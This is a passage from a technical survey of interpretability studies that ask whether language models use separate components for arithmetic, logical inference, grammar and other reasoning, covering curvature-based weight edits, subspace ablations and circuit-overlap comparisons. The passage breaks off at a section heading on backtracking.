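Curvature averaged over many texts shows how widely the model uses a direction. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 50 on 1% of texts and 0 on the rest, and another has a curvature of 2 on every text. The averages are 0.5 and 2, so the first direction looks flatter even though it matters much more to the few texts that depend on it. A memorized passage depends on directions that the model uses for hardly any other text, so these directions should be among the flat ones.

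Nobody can calculate the curvature along every direction of a model with 7 billion weights, so the researchers used an approximation called K-FAC. For each weight matrix *W*, it needs two sets of averages:

$$A = \mathbb{E}[a a^\top], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[g g^\top]$$

Here *a* is the vector of inputs to the matrix, and *g* records how sensitive the loss is to each of its outputs. The researchers collected both over about 20 million tokens of text like the text in the model's training data. The eigenvectors $v_j$ of *A* are the main patterns in the inputs, and each has a strength $\mu_j$. The eigenvectors $u_i$ of *G* are the output patterns to which the loss reacts, with strengths $\lambda_i$. One can then write the matrix as a sum over pairs of patterns:

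$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top, \qquad \text{average curvature of pair } (i,j) \approx \lambda_i \mu_j$$

Each pair is a weight direction that turns one input pattern into one output pattern, and $C_{ij}$ is how much of that direction the matrix contains. The edit ranks the pairs by the product λμ, keeps them from the top until they account for 60% of the total, and deletes the rest. With strengths of 4 and 1 for the outputs and 3 and 1 for the inputs, the four products are 12, 4, 3 and 1. The largest is 60% of the total of 20, so the edit would keep 60% of the curvature but delete three of the four directions.

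Merullo and colleagues applied the edit to OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 32 layers and public training data. They edited only the MLPs in layers 23, 24 and 25, changing the two weight matrices in each that take input from the residual stream. They chose these layers and the 60% threshold to remove memorized text while keeping the model's general performance, not for their effect on mathematics. The table shows how much of the original accuracy remained after the edit.

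| Kind of task | Accuracy relative to the unedited model |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

Mathematical ability declined more than any other ability except recitation. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while the computer science score went from 26.1% to 26.3%.

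### What survived the edit

The percentages above include correct guesses, so the next table gives the scores as *R*, the share of above-chance accuracy that remains. Several of the tasks below come from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems.

| Task | Chance | Before | After | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step arithmetic | 0% | 29.2% | 11.6% | 0.40 |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | about 10% | 23.4% | 15.8% | 0.43 |
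| Following directions | 50% | 70.8% | 62.4% | 0.60 |
| Counting objects | about 0% | 62.4% | 39.6% | 0.63 |
| GSM8K | 0% | 67.5% | 44.7% | 0.66 |
| Ordering seven objects from clues | 14% | 32.8% | 30.4% | 0.87 |
| Ordering five objects from clues | 20% | 40.4% | 40.4% | 1.00 |
| Deciding who tells the truth | 50% | 82.4% | 82.8% | 1.01 |
| Boolean expressions | 50% | 76.4% | 81.2% | 1.18 |

The edit mainly hurt tasks that require arithmetic. Following directions, which looks like a reasoning task, is one of them because the model has to add up steps to work out whether a list of moves leads back to the starting point. Tasks with little or no arithmetic kept almost all of their above-chance accuracy. Some other scores also stayed stable, but they don't show whether the edit reduced the model's ability, because the model was already guessing. For instance, it scored 34.8% before the edit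 on tracking three objects as people swap them, where chance is 33%.

In one GSM8K problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model's solution matched the original model's word for word through 4 × 20 = 80 and 2 × 80 = 160, but then gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. The edited model chose every step correctly and failed only at the one sum with three operands. Merullo and colleagues say that other pairs of solutions were less alike.

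The 4.8-point gain on Boolean expressions may come partly from wrong reasoning that happened to produce right answers. In the researchers' example, the unedited model evaluated "False or not (True) and False" as True, while the edited model correctly answered False. But the edited model grouped the expression incorrectly and evaluated "False or not (True)" as True, and its answer was right only because the final "and False" made the result False anyway. The example does show that the edited model could still write a long, structured solution, so the edit did not simply damage long answers.

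General damage to the model doesn't explain the pattern either. The edit raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next token, from 19.0 to 22.8 on ordinary text. Merullo and colleagues compared the edit with Balanced Subnet, a method that removes a given set of memorized passages by learning which individual weights to delete. Balanced Subnet raised perplexity slightly more, to 23.6, but GSM8K accuracy fell only to 61.0%. However, it lowered the object-counting score by 16.8 points, so that skill may be fragile under many kinds of edit.

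### Memorized sums or precise machinery

Merullo and colleagues leave open what the deleted directions contained. The model may have memorized many sums, some of which the edit erased. Or the directions may belong to a precise mechanism for calculation that ordinary text rarely uses, such as the rotations that Kantamneni and Tegmark propose. Average curvature cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because a direction used only for arithmetic will look flat in a sample of general text whether it stores one sum or helps to calculate thousands.

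The results on facts suggest that the edit damages rare facts much more than common ones. Accuracy on the most common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few points at most, while accuracy on company CEOs, one of the rarest kinds, fell by 78%. Comparing sums that are common in the training text with rare sums of similar size would help to settle whether the model stores sums one by one or calculates them all with the same machinery. The edit should damage the rare sums more if the model stores them, and both groups about equally if it calculates them.

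Because of how the edit ranks directions, it can also damage two skills that share no parts. It damaged both factual recall and calculation, but Stolfo and colleagues had found that the units most important for arithmetic and for factual questions in one late layer overlapped no more than expected by chance. Both results can hold if facts and sums depend on different directions that are each too rare for the edit to keep.

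The location of the edit is a more serious problem for the claim that inference uses broad, shared directions. Models calculate in their late MLPs, and the researchers deleted flat directions from three late MLPs, in layers 23 to 25. If OLMo-2 carries out most logical inference in earlier layers, the edit would have spared logic even if inference depends on narrow directions of its own in those layers. The experiment is good evidence that calculation relies partly on narrowly used directions in late MLPs, but it is weaker evidence about how the model represents logic.

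Even calculation depends only partly on the deleted directions. The edited model still solved about two thirds of the GSM8K problems that the original could solve, so a large part of the skill lies outside those directions or has backups outside them.

### A small subspace that carries one-step inference

Kean and Boix-Adsera tried to remove a model's ability to do inference while sparing its ability to calculate. Their inference task is to judge whether an argument with two premises is valid. For example, "If the lamp is old, then it is green" and "The lamp is old" imply that the lamp is green, but the same rule and "The lamp is green" do not imply that the lamp is old. The researchers generated 10,720 such arguments, half of them valid, in 14 styles of wording. Some used made-up words in place of ordinary ones, so that a model could not rely on what it had learned about things such as lamps.

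They call their method the minimal viable subspace. It searches one layer at a time for the smallest set of directions in the residual stream that still supports the task. Let *h* be the stream at some position, μ its average over neutral text, and *U* a matrix whose *k* columns are the directions to keep. The researchers then replace the stream at every position with

$$h' = \mu + UU^\top (h - \mu)$$

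which preserves how *h* differs from the average along the *k* chosen directions and resets everything else to the average. An optimizer adjusts *U* until the model's probabilities for the next token match those of the intact model as closely as possible. The search doesn't use the correct answers, so it looks for directions that preserve what the model does, including its mistakes.

Repeating this for different values of *k* shows how few directions are enough. Because the optimizer can miss a smaller solution, the number it finds is only an upper limit. To test necessity, the researchers reverse the operation and remove only the chosen directions:

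$$h' = \mu + (I - UU^\top)(h - \mu)$$

In Qwen3-8B, retaining only two directions at layer 22, out of the 4,096 dimensions of the residual stream, was enough to keep accuracy high on new arguments. In Gemma-4-12B, one direction at layer 21 of 48 was enough. Averaged over the two models, accuracy stayed at 96% or higher whether the arguments had new content, unfamiliar styles of wording or made-up words. Removing these directions reduced accuracy to 50–51%, which is what guessing would give.

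Removing the directions had little effect on answering factual questions, recalling words from a list, ignoring distracting information, or multiplying. Keeping only the directions reduced these abilities to chance or below. Predictions for ordinary text also stayed close to the original after removal but changed greatly when only the directions remained. At these two layers, the subspace therefore meets the tests of necessity, selectivity and compactness, and a limited version of sufficiency.

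The experiment tested calculation only with one-digit multiplication problems, such as 4 × 9, which both models solve almost perfectly. It left out two-digit products because Qwen got only half of them right even when intact. A model could easily have memorized the one-digit multiplication table, so the experiment shows that recall of these products survives. It does not test longer calculations or word problems.

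In neuropsychology, a double dissociation occurs when one kind of damage impairs skill X but spares skill Y, and another impairs Y but spares X. Together, the edit by Merullo and colleagues and the ablation by Kean and Boix-Adsera resemble a double dissociation, but the researchers used different models and different tests of both skills. The evidence would be much stronger if someone ran both interventions on one model, using the same logic and arithmetic problems.

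### The verdict and the work behind it

A one- or two-dimensional subspace seems far too small for logical inference, so it may hold only the result. Because the task has two possible answers, a single number can record the model's decision, for example a positive value for "valid" and a negative one for "invalid". The model can then do all the reading and comparing in earlier layers, which the experiment leaves untouched.

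Any yes-or-no question would probably give a similar result. Suppose a researcher asks a model whether 36 + 59 is greater than 90 and runs the same search on a layer just after the comparison. One direction should be enough to preserve the answer, and removing it should reduce the model to guessing. The direction would record only which side of 90 the sum fell on, so this would not show that the model adds in one dimension.

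Several results fit this explanation. The smallest sufficient subspace shrinks with depth, as expected if the model gradually reduces two premises and a conclusion to a single judgement. The layers where one or two directions are enough are close to the first layer where classifiers can detect the argument's validity from the residual stream. When arguments are plotted along the two directions at layer 22 of Qwen, a line separates the valid ones from the invalid ones.

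*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) offers more direct evidence that a direction for "valid" may partly express a broader judgement that something is right. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, adding a single direction to the activations was enough to control whether the model judged an argument valid. Another single direction controlled whether it judged a statement plausible, and the two directions were similar. Kean and Boix-Adsera's subspace works on arguments with made-up words, so it cannot depend on plausibility alone. But none of their comparison tasks involves judging whether a statement is plausible, so the subspace might serve such judgements too.

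The subspace also seems to encode more than whether an argument is valid. In Gemma, a plot of two such directions shows separate clusters for different forms of argument, even equally valid ones. These directions seem to retain some information about how the conclusion relates to the premises. However, the ablation in Gemma used only one direction, so it is unclear how much of this structure it removed.

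The subspace also does more than help the model write its reply, because many of the comparison tasks used the same replies, "1" and "2", and the model could still do them after the ablation at the middle layers.

The separation is less clear for longer deductions. PrOntoQA tests whether a model can draw conclusions one to three steps away from a set of rules about invented categories. Both keeping and removing the subspace affected performance. The single-step directions may therefore contribute to longer inference without being enough for it, although the effect is hard to measure because Qwen's accuracy on this test is low even without any intervention.

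Finding the components that compute the verdict would require looking at earlier layers, where the necessary subspace is larger. Kean and Boix-Adsera suggest finding the directions that several tasks share and subtracting them from the logic subspace, which might leave directions that affect only logic at every layer. Like the weights that Christ and colleagues selected by subtraction, the remaining directions would probably be selective but not sufficient.

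### Abstraction in the middle layers

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, looked for the stage at which a model moves from particular words to the relations between them. They used sequences that follow a pattern such as ABBA, which could be "cat dog dog cat" or "oil pig pig oil". For each layer of Qwen3-8B, they trained a classifier to identify the pattern from what the layer adds to the residual stream. They trained it on sequences made from one list of words and tested it on sequences made from another, with no words in common.

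The classifiers transferred best in the middle layers. At about the same depth, the word the model had just seen became harder to identify from a layer's contribution, and the activations varied along fewer dimensions. These results suggest that the middle layers represent the pattern in a form that depends little on the words. The samples were small, with 20 sequences for each of six patterns in each list, and a classifier shows only that the information is available, not that the model uses it.

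To test whether reasoning depends on this stage, the researchers scored each attention head by how its activity combined with that of other heads while the model solved GSM8K problems. Some heads mostly preserved information that several heads already shared. Others carried information that was available only from pairs of heads together. These combining heads were most common in the middle layers. The researchers then switched off heads in Gemma 3 12B one after another. GSM8K accuracy fell most when they started with the combining heads, less when they chose heads at random, and least when they started with the preserving heads.

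Zhang and colleagues report the same broad pattern in five models with 4 to 14 billion weights, but "middle" covers a wide range of layers. In Qwen3-4B, the combining heads were concentrated in the early to middle layers. The researchers attributed this to the model's smaller depth after seeing the result. The scores come from only ten GSM8K questions, and the method reduces each head's activity at each token to a single number, the size of its output.

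A larger problem for the split between calculation and inference is that GSM8K requires both. In Llama 3 8B, layers 13 to 18 of 32, all middle layers, select the operation, retrieve the operands and begin the calculation. Heads that copy operands could easily rank among the most important in an ablation scored on GSM8K, even though copying a number involves no abstraction. Testing the model on ABBA patterns and on bare sums with these heads switched off would show which skill they support.

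The word patterns contain no numbers, so the way the middle layers process them is unlikely to be specific to mathematics. Recognizing that "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" share a form resembles recognizing that two word problems with different stories both call for a subtraction. If the same components do both, the model chooses the steps in a mathematical problem using components that are also used outside mathematics. The late MLPs that carry out the sums are much more specialized. Zhang and colleagues did not include a task without reasoning in their ablations, so their experiments cannot show how much else depends on these middle layers.

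## Mathematics, language, code and everyday reasoning

Most of the experiments so far started from mathematics and then tested a few other skills to see whether ablation had impaired them. Several groups have instead located the components that matter for each of many tasks, from grammar to intuitive physics, and measured how much the components for any two tasks overlap. Studies that compare circuits suggest that the components most responsible for answering a sum do little for grammar. It is much less clear whether mathematics has components that logic and code do not use.

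The idea that mathematical skill is separable from language comes from neuroscience. In people, a network of brain areas responds to spoken and written language but hardly at all to mathematics, music or computer code, and some patients who have lost most of their grammar through brain damage can still do arithmetic with nested operations. Mathematics, logic and code engage the multiple-demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas that becomes more active on almost any difficult task. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2023) drew on such findings to distinguish command of the form of language from abilities that people exercise through language, such as reasoning. Some neuroscientists dispute this account of the brain, partly because it relies heavily on brain scans.

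### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Han and colleagues sorted their 46 tasks by the human brain network that each presumably engages. Eight tasks concern language, mostly agreement between words. Nine concern the physical world, such as whether a rubber duck floats, and nine concern people, such as how Ali feels after winning a competition. The researchers call the other 20 formal reasoning: nine arithmetic tasks, four logic tasks, and seven tasks with code, sorting or number sequences. They acknowledge that many of these tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner, so the sorting is partly a hypothesis.

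For each task, they scored every MLP neuron with the fast approximation to patching and kept those with the highest positive scores, up to 0.1% of the model's neurons. This gave lists of 1,311 to 2,523 neurons. Averaged over the six models, the lists for two tasks from the same domain had an intersection over union of 12.9%, compared with 3.0% for two tasks from different domains. A clustering algorithm given only the overlaps came close to reproducing the four domains, with an agreement score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance.

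The researchers then tested the lists by ablation. They ran the model on one task while setting the neurons listed for another task to the activity they would have on the altered version of the task being run. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains. The table shows the results for each domain.

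| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

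Neurons that matter for formal reasoning thus have little effect on grammar or on everyday reasoning about objects and people. Ablating the neurons of the other domains likewise lowered accuracy on formal reasoning by only 1.9 points. But 190 of the 290 pairs of tasks that share a domain are pairs of formal-reasoning tasks, so the averages of 12.9% and 25.9 points mostly describe that domain. The separation is weaker for everyday reasoning, and for social reasoning the difference between the two ablation results was not statistically significant.

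The size of the losses depends on the type of ablation. Replacing neurons' activity with activity from an altered prompt removes information and also pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, ablating the neurons of one formal-reasoning task lowered accuracy on the other formal-reasoning tasks by 32.9 points with activity from the altered prompt, 8.0 points with average activity, and 6.2 points with zeros. The model can therefore do most formal reasoning without any one task's top neurons, although corrupting them causes many errors. The evidence for selectivity is stronger, since ablation with averages and zeros lowered accuracy in the other domains by only 0.6 and 0.7 points.

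The neurons for all four domains lie mostly in the same middle-to-late layers, so removing whole layers would not separate the domains. Language is the only domain that also has many top neurons in the early layers. Han and colleagues suggest that a model first uses these early neurons to parse the text, then passes the result to neurons that specialize in each kind of reasoning.

### Arithmetic, logic and code in one domain

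Han and colleagues group arithmetic with logic and code because people use the multiple-demand network for all three. Their result therefore shows that a model separates formal reasoning from grammar, but not whether it also separates arithmetic from logic or code. The supplement gives figures only for the domain as a whole. The researchers report that tasks of different types within a domain, such as mathematics and code, share substantially more neurons than tasks from different domains. They publish a diagram of the links between tasks but no number for mathematics and code.

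The average of 14.2% is compatible with a wide range of answers. The 190 pairs of formal-reasoning tasks consist of 63 pairs of the same type, such as two arithmetic tasks, and 127 pairs of different types, such as arithmetic and logic. Suppose the 127 mixed pairs overlapped by only 3.1%, the same as formal reasoning and the other domains. The 63 pairs of the same type would then need an average overlap of

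$$\frac{190 \times 14.2 - 127 \times 3.1}{63} \approx 36.6\%$$

to produce the published average. That is a high figure but not an absurd one, since several of the arithmetic tasks are nearly the same task. For example, one adds and subtracts two numbers in digits and another does so in words. The researchers' statement about mathematics and code rules out this extreme case, but the true overlap between arithmetic and code could lie anywhere between the two figures.

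Some overlap between mathematics and code is expected because several of the code tasks involve arithmetic. In one, the model reads a short Python function that multiplies its input by 4 and adds 3, and must predict the output for an input of 4, which is 19. Another contains a loop that multiplies numbers together. If these tasks account for the overlap, the model uses the same neurons to calculate inside a program as outside one. This would resemble Claude 3.5 Haiku's reuse of an addition feature in academic citations, and would be little evidence of whether reading code draws on mathematical skill.

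Other code tasks, such as picking an item from a list of fruit by its position, need no arithmetic. Comparing these with the arithmetic tasks would isolate the overlap that does not come from arithmetic, and Han and colleagues already have the overlap for every pair. The other evidence on code is indirect. In the layer-pruning experiments, removing certain single layers damaged both arithmetic and the writing of short programs, but a layer contains tens of thousands of neurons, and the two skills could use different ones.

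For logic, the problem is the choice of paired prompts. In three of the four logic tasks, the two versions differ only in whether they ask which statement is right or which is wrong. For example, the model reads "U ∨ W. ¬U." ("U or W, and not U") and must choose between W and ¬W. In both versions, it needs to work out that W follows. A neuron that represents this conclusion is equally active in both runs and so scores zero, while a neuron that distinguishes "right" from "wrong" scores highly. The neurons on these lists may therefore help the model choose an option without contributing to inference.

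Two of the physical tasks use the same device, such as asking which object is easier or harder to stack. This may partly explain why physical reasoning has the highest overlap with other domains, though nobody has tested it. The logic subspace that Kean and Boix-Adsera found is more direct evidence of how logic relates to calculation, but they tested only one-digit multiplication.

### Comparing the overlap with chance

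The 3.0% overlap between domains is about 60 times the chance level, since two random lists that each contain 0.1% of the neurons would overlap by only 0.05%. If only about half of the neurons have positive scores, the chance level is about 0.1% and the ratio about 30. Han and colleagues rescaled the overlaps for their diagram, but the 12.9% and 3.0% are raw values.

In Llama 3.1 70B, a list of the top 0.1% of neurons for a task contains about 2,294 neurons. Two tasks from different domains, with an overlap of 3.0%, typically share roughly 134 of these, compared with two expected by chance, so about 94% of the neurons on each list are different. Two tasks from the same domain, with an overlap of 12.9%, typically share about 524, which is less than a quarter of each list.

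The result also depends on how long the lists are. The table gives the average overlap for four list lengths, along with the chance level for lists drawn from all neurons.

| Share of neurons listed | Same domain | Different domains | Chance | Different domains / chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.025% | 96 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% | 60 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 9 |
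| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 4 |

When each list contains 5% of the neurons, the lists for two tasks from the same domain overlap only 1.4 times as much as those for two tasks from different domains. Ablation also becomes less domain-specific as the lists grow. In Qwen2.5-32B, ablating lists of 0.1% lowered accuracy by an average of 18.3 points within a domain and 2.0 points elsewhere, while ablating lists of 5% lowered it by 43.0 and 16.6 points. (These averages count each domain equally, so they differ from the overall figures above.) Specialization is strongest among the few neurons with the highest scores, and an ablation large enough to severely reduce accuracy in one domain also noticeably reduces it in the others.

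The lists also leave out much of what a model needs. Han and colleagues scored neurons only at the last token of the prompt and did not score attention heads. For "36 + 59 =", the lists therefore cannot include the neurons that process 36 at its own position or the heads that bring the operands together. The earlier evidence suggests that number representations at the operand positions are among the most widely shared parts of the process.

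To test whether the four domains might emerge simply because tasks in the same domain use similar words, the researchers measured the similarity of the prompts in four ways and ran the same clustering on each. The best of these measures, a model that compares whole sentences, reached an agreement score of 0.39, half the 0.78 that the neurons achieved. After the researchers controlled for this sentence similarity, tasks from the same domain still shared more neurons, but the effect was only about a third as large as with the other three measures.

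They also ran the analysis on GPT-2 Small, which could do the language tasks but failed the rest. The three kinds of reasoning did not separate in this model, and they conclude that the separation depends on a model being able to do the tasks. This control is weaker than it looks because GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer to both versions of a reasoning problem, so there was probably no consistent set of neurons for the method to find. Part of the grouping may also reflect the form of the answers. All the arithmetic tasks and many of the code tasks end in a number, while the physical and social tasks end in words. Neurons in late layers that promote number tokens would make arithmetic and code look related even if the model reached the numbers in different ways.

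### Running grammar tasks on arithmetic circuits

In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano compared fewer tasks but controlled them more tightly, using ten tasks and five open models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. The arithmetic tasks ask for the value of expressions such as 2 × 12 + 3, in digits or in number words. Other tasks use the same expressions but require no calculation, such as writing them out in words. The grammar tasks include making a verb agree with its subject and choosing "he" or "she", and a vocabulary task asks what category roses belong to.

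Their circuits consist of edges, the connections along which one head or MLP passes its output to another. For each task they kept the 2.5% of edges with the highest scores. They measured each circuit's faithfulness *F* on its own task and on the others. The table shows part of the results for Qwen3-8B.

| Circuit found with | Sums in digits | Sums in words | Word problems | Writing out expressions | Subject–verb agreement | "He" or "she" |
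|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.57 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Word problems | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Writing out expressions | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 | 0.48 |

The circuits for sums written in digits and in words share many edges and are nearly interchangeable, so the model seems to calculate with much the same connections in either notation. This is good evidence that the circuits reflect the calculation and not just the tokens in the prompt.

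Neither arithmetic circuit recovers any of the model's preference for the right verb or pronoun, but the circuit for subject–verb agreement recovers 0.24 on sums in digits, 40% of what the arithmetic circuit itself recovers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuits for agreement, pronouns and categories recover between 0.17 and 0.34, while in Gemma 2 2B they recover less than 0.1. In the larger models, a grammar circuit therefore seems to include some edges that the model also uses for sums. The researchers suggest that a few shared edges may have a large effect, so that counting common edges understates their importance.

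Writing out expressions involves no calculation, yet the circuit for it recovers 0.48 on sums, or 80% of what the arithmetic circuit recovers. This may be partly because every circuit gets a fixed 2.5% of the edges, so a task that needs fewer gets extra ones, some of which may help with sums. When the researchers kept only the smallest circuit that reached a faithfulness of 0.85 on its own task, the expression-writing circuits transferred less, and the divide between arithmetic and grammar became clearer. The fixed size also leaves the arithmetic circuits incomplete. They recover only 0.60 of the preference on their own task in Qwen3-8B and 0.41 in Gemma.

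Word problems fall in between. Their circuit does as well on sums as the arithmetic circuit and also does well at writing out expressions, but it transfers almost nothing to grammar. The models had to answer in a single token without a chain of thought, and none got more than 36.8% right. A faithfulness of 0.99 is still possible because *F* depends only on whether the model favours the original problem's answer over the altered problem's answer, even if its first choice is a third number. The altered problems also keep the story and change the numbers, so the circuits can't reveal much of what the model uses to understand the story. The result is therefore weak evidence about how models solve word problems.

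One comparison tests an idea from linguistics, that sentences and arithmetic expressions have the same kind of nested structure. In "many students study", the first two words form a group, just as 2 × 5 does in 6 + 2 × 5. The models had to identify the main word of such a group in a sentence, or the part of an expression to calculate first. In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for expressions recovered 0.14 on sentences, and the circuit for sentences recovered 0.18 on expressions. On this evidence, the models don't use one general mechanism for both kinds of nesting.

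### Tasks about the form of language

Hanna and colleagues looked for a language network in five open models with 2 to 8 billion weights. They compared five tasks about the form of language, such as agreement and the plurals of invented words, with tasks that use language for something else, such as recalling a capital city, tracking which object is in which box, and predicting a war's end date that falls after its start date. They call the language tasks "formal", which refers to the form of language, not formal reasoning.

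They found the smallest circuit of edges that reached a faithfulness of 0.85 on each task. If the models had a single network for the form of language, the circuits for the five language tasks should overlap heavily with one another and little with the rest. The median overlap was 0.15 for pairs of language tasks, and 0.11 both for pairs of other tasks and for mixed pairs. These are well above chance, about 0.015 for two circuits that each contain 3% of the edges, but the differences between them are small. Clustering by overlap grouped the task about the dates of wars, the only one that required numerical reasoning, with agreement and plurals.

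The researchers then measured how well each circuit worked on the other tasks. Circuits for language tasks had a median faithfulness of 0.11 on other language tasks, and circuits for non-language tasks had a median of 0.14 on other non-language tasks. For transfers between the two groups, the medians were 0.01 and 0.05. All these values are low, but clustering by faithfulness separated the language tasks from the rest. The separation was clearer for circuits of whole heads and MLPs, and for circuits of individual entries in the vectors that heads and MLPs write.

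Hanna and colleagues used arithmetic to check whether circuits for language and for other skills overlap only because every task is written as a sentence. They tested it only in Llama 3 8B, because the other models split numbers into tokens differently. Prompts such as "25 + 3 =" are not sentences, and neither are the prompts for a task in which the model repeats the last of four random tokens. The circuits for these two tasks still overlapped with the language circuits by an average of 0.09, almost as much as the circuits for tasks written in sentences did. The arithmetic circuit did not overlap especially strongly with the circuit for the dates of wars, even though both tasks involve numbers.

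Many of the edges that the circuits share connect MLPs, and these edges run through the full depth of the models. Hanna and colleagues call them an "MLP backbone". When they removed the edges that appeared in every circuit, the circuits shrank to half their size or less, but the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. So pairs or small groups of tasks also share edges.

### Methods borrowed from brain scanning

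Neuroscientists often find specialized brain areas with a localizer, a pair of conditions that differ in the ability of interest. To find the language network, for example, they compare brain activity when people read sentences and when they read lists of made-up words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied this method to 18 language models. Ablating the 1% of units that most clearly distinguished sentences from made-up words disrupted the models' next-word predictions much more than ablating the same number of random units.

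The method worked less well for reasoning. AlKhamissi and colleagues also used the localizer for the multiple-demand network, and ablating the units it found lowered scores on mathematics benchmarks in some models but not in others. Their localizer for reasoning about other people's beliefs gave equally mixed results.

A follow-up by an overlapping team, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), had more discouraging results. It tested 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion weights. Its mathematical localizer compares hard additions and subtractions with easy ones. Zeroing the 1% of units with the highest activity did not lower accuracy on multiple-choice questions from MATH significantly more than zeroing random units did. Zeroing the 1% with the lowest activity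 lowered accuracy significantly more than either. On three tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs, zeroing the units from the mathematical localizer lowered accuracy more than zeroing those from the belief localizer.

These failures probably reflect the method more than the models. Comparing easy and hard sums cancels out everything they have in common, including most of the machinery for adding. The remaining units may respond to difficulty, longer numbers or unusual tokens. The method also selects units by their activity, not by their effect on the answer. The units are entries in each layer's output vector, not neurons, and Jamaa and colleagues set them to zero. Hanna and colleagues object to the same kind of ablation in the original language study, and argue that its localizer may have just picked up the few entries with extremely large activity.

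### Why the results differ

Han and colleagues found clear groups of tasks by counting shared neurons, but Hanna and colleagues found almost none by counting shared edges. The results differ partly because of the units counted. An edge connects a whole MLP to another component, so if addition and grammar both rely on the connection from MLP 20 to MLP 25, their circuits share that edge even if the two tasks use entirely different neurons inside both MLPs. Comparing neurons can distinguish such tasks. Li and Subramani's circuits also looked much more selective at the level of neurons. The "neurons" in Hanna and colleagues' finest analysis are entries of output vectors, so even that analysis does not replicate Han and colleagues' count.

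The results also depend on the measure. Overlap gives every member of a circuit the same weight. If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 10, their overlap is 10/190, or about 5%, which suggests two separate mechanisms. But if those 10 edges carry most of the information both tasks need, each circuit will do well on the other's task. Faithfulness captures this, and on that measure Hanna and colleagues and Kisako and colleagues broadly agree that tasks about linguistic form make up a separate group.

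The choice of tasks probably explains even more. Three of Han and colleagues' eight language tasks test agreement between a noun and a word such as "this" or "those", and their arithmetic tasks are variations on a few operations. Such similar tasks raise the overlap within a domain. In Hanna and colleagues' study, the closest pair was naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country, with an overlap of 0.43, far above any group average. The five language tasks in that study are otherwise quite different from one another.

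Closely related grammar tasks may share components in other studies too. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) report that different types of syntactic agreement use the same units. Han and colleagues would also divide Hanna and colleagues' other tasks among several domains. There was little reason to expect tasks about capital cities and tasks about the contents of boxes to rely on the same components.

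Han and colleagues also studied larger models, with 24 to 123 billion weights and further training to follow instructions, while Hanna and colleagues studied base models with at most 8 billion weights. Larger models may separate skills more cleanly. But Kisako and colleagues found a divide between arithmetic and grammar in models as small as the ones Hanna and colleagues studied, so size cannot be the whole explanation.

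The studies use different kinds of paired prompts, which changes what counts as an arithmetic component. Han and colleagues change one number, or the constant in a linear equation. Hanna and colleagues change the numbers and keep the operator. Kisako and colleagues change the whole expression, for example from 2 × 12 + 3 to 13 − 4 + 9, so their circuits should also include components that read the operators.

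All three groups use pairs of prompts that share most of their general features, so they are liable to miss the components that every task needs. The MLP backbone suggests that there are many of these. None of the groups ran sums on an arithmetic circuit alone, with everything else held at a neutral average, and then restored other components until the model could add again. The number restored would directly measure how much machinery arithmetic shares with the model's other abilities.

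## Planning and backtracking in models trained to solve long problems

The experiments so far used tasks that a model finishes in one token or, for word problems, a few dozen. A hard competition problem or a formal proof can take thousands. The model has to plan an approach, track intermediate results, check them, and give up an approach that fails. Short tasks hardly test these abilities. Kean and Boix-Adsera, for example, turned off their models' long-form reasoning mode and had them judge one-step arguments with a single character.

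Checking matters more as a solution gets longer. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time and a problem takes 200 steps. Without checking, it gets every step right 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). If it catches and corrects nine errors out of ten, it succeeds 82% of the time. On a single step, the same checking ability would raise accuracy only from 99% to 99.9%, so an ablation that destroyed this ability would barely change the score on a test of single steps.

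Hard mathematics requires checking results and dropping failing plans as well as calculating. Programmers and lawyers also check their work and change plans, so these may be general abilities. Most of the evidence comes from reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers make these models by further training an ordinary base model. In distillation, the model learns to imitate solutions that a stronger model wrote. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own solutions, and training reinforces those that reach the right answer.

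### A direction that triggers backtracking

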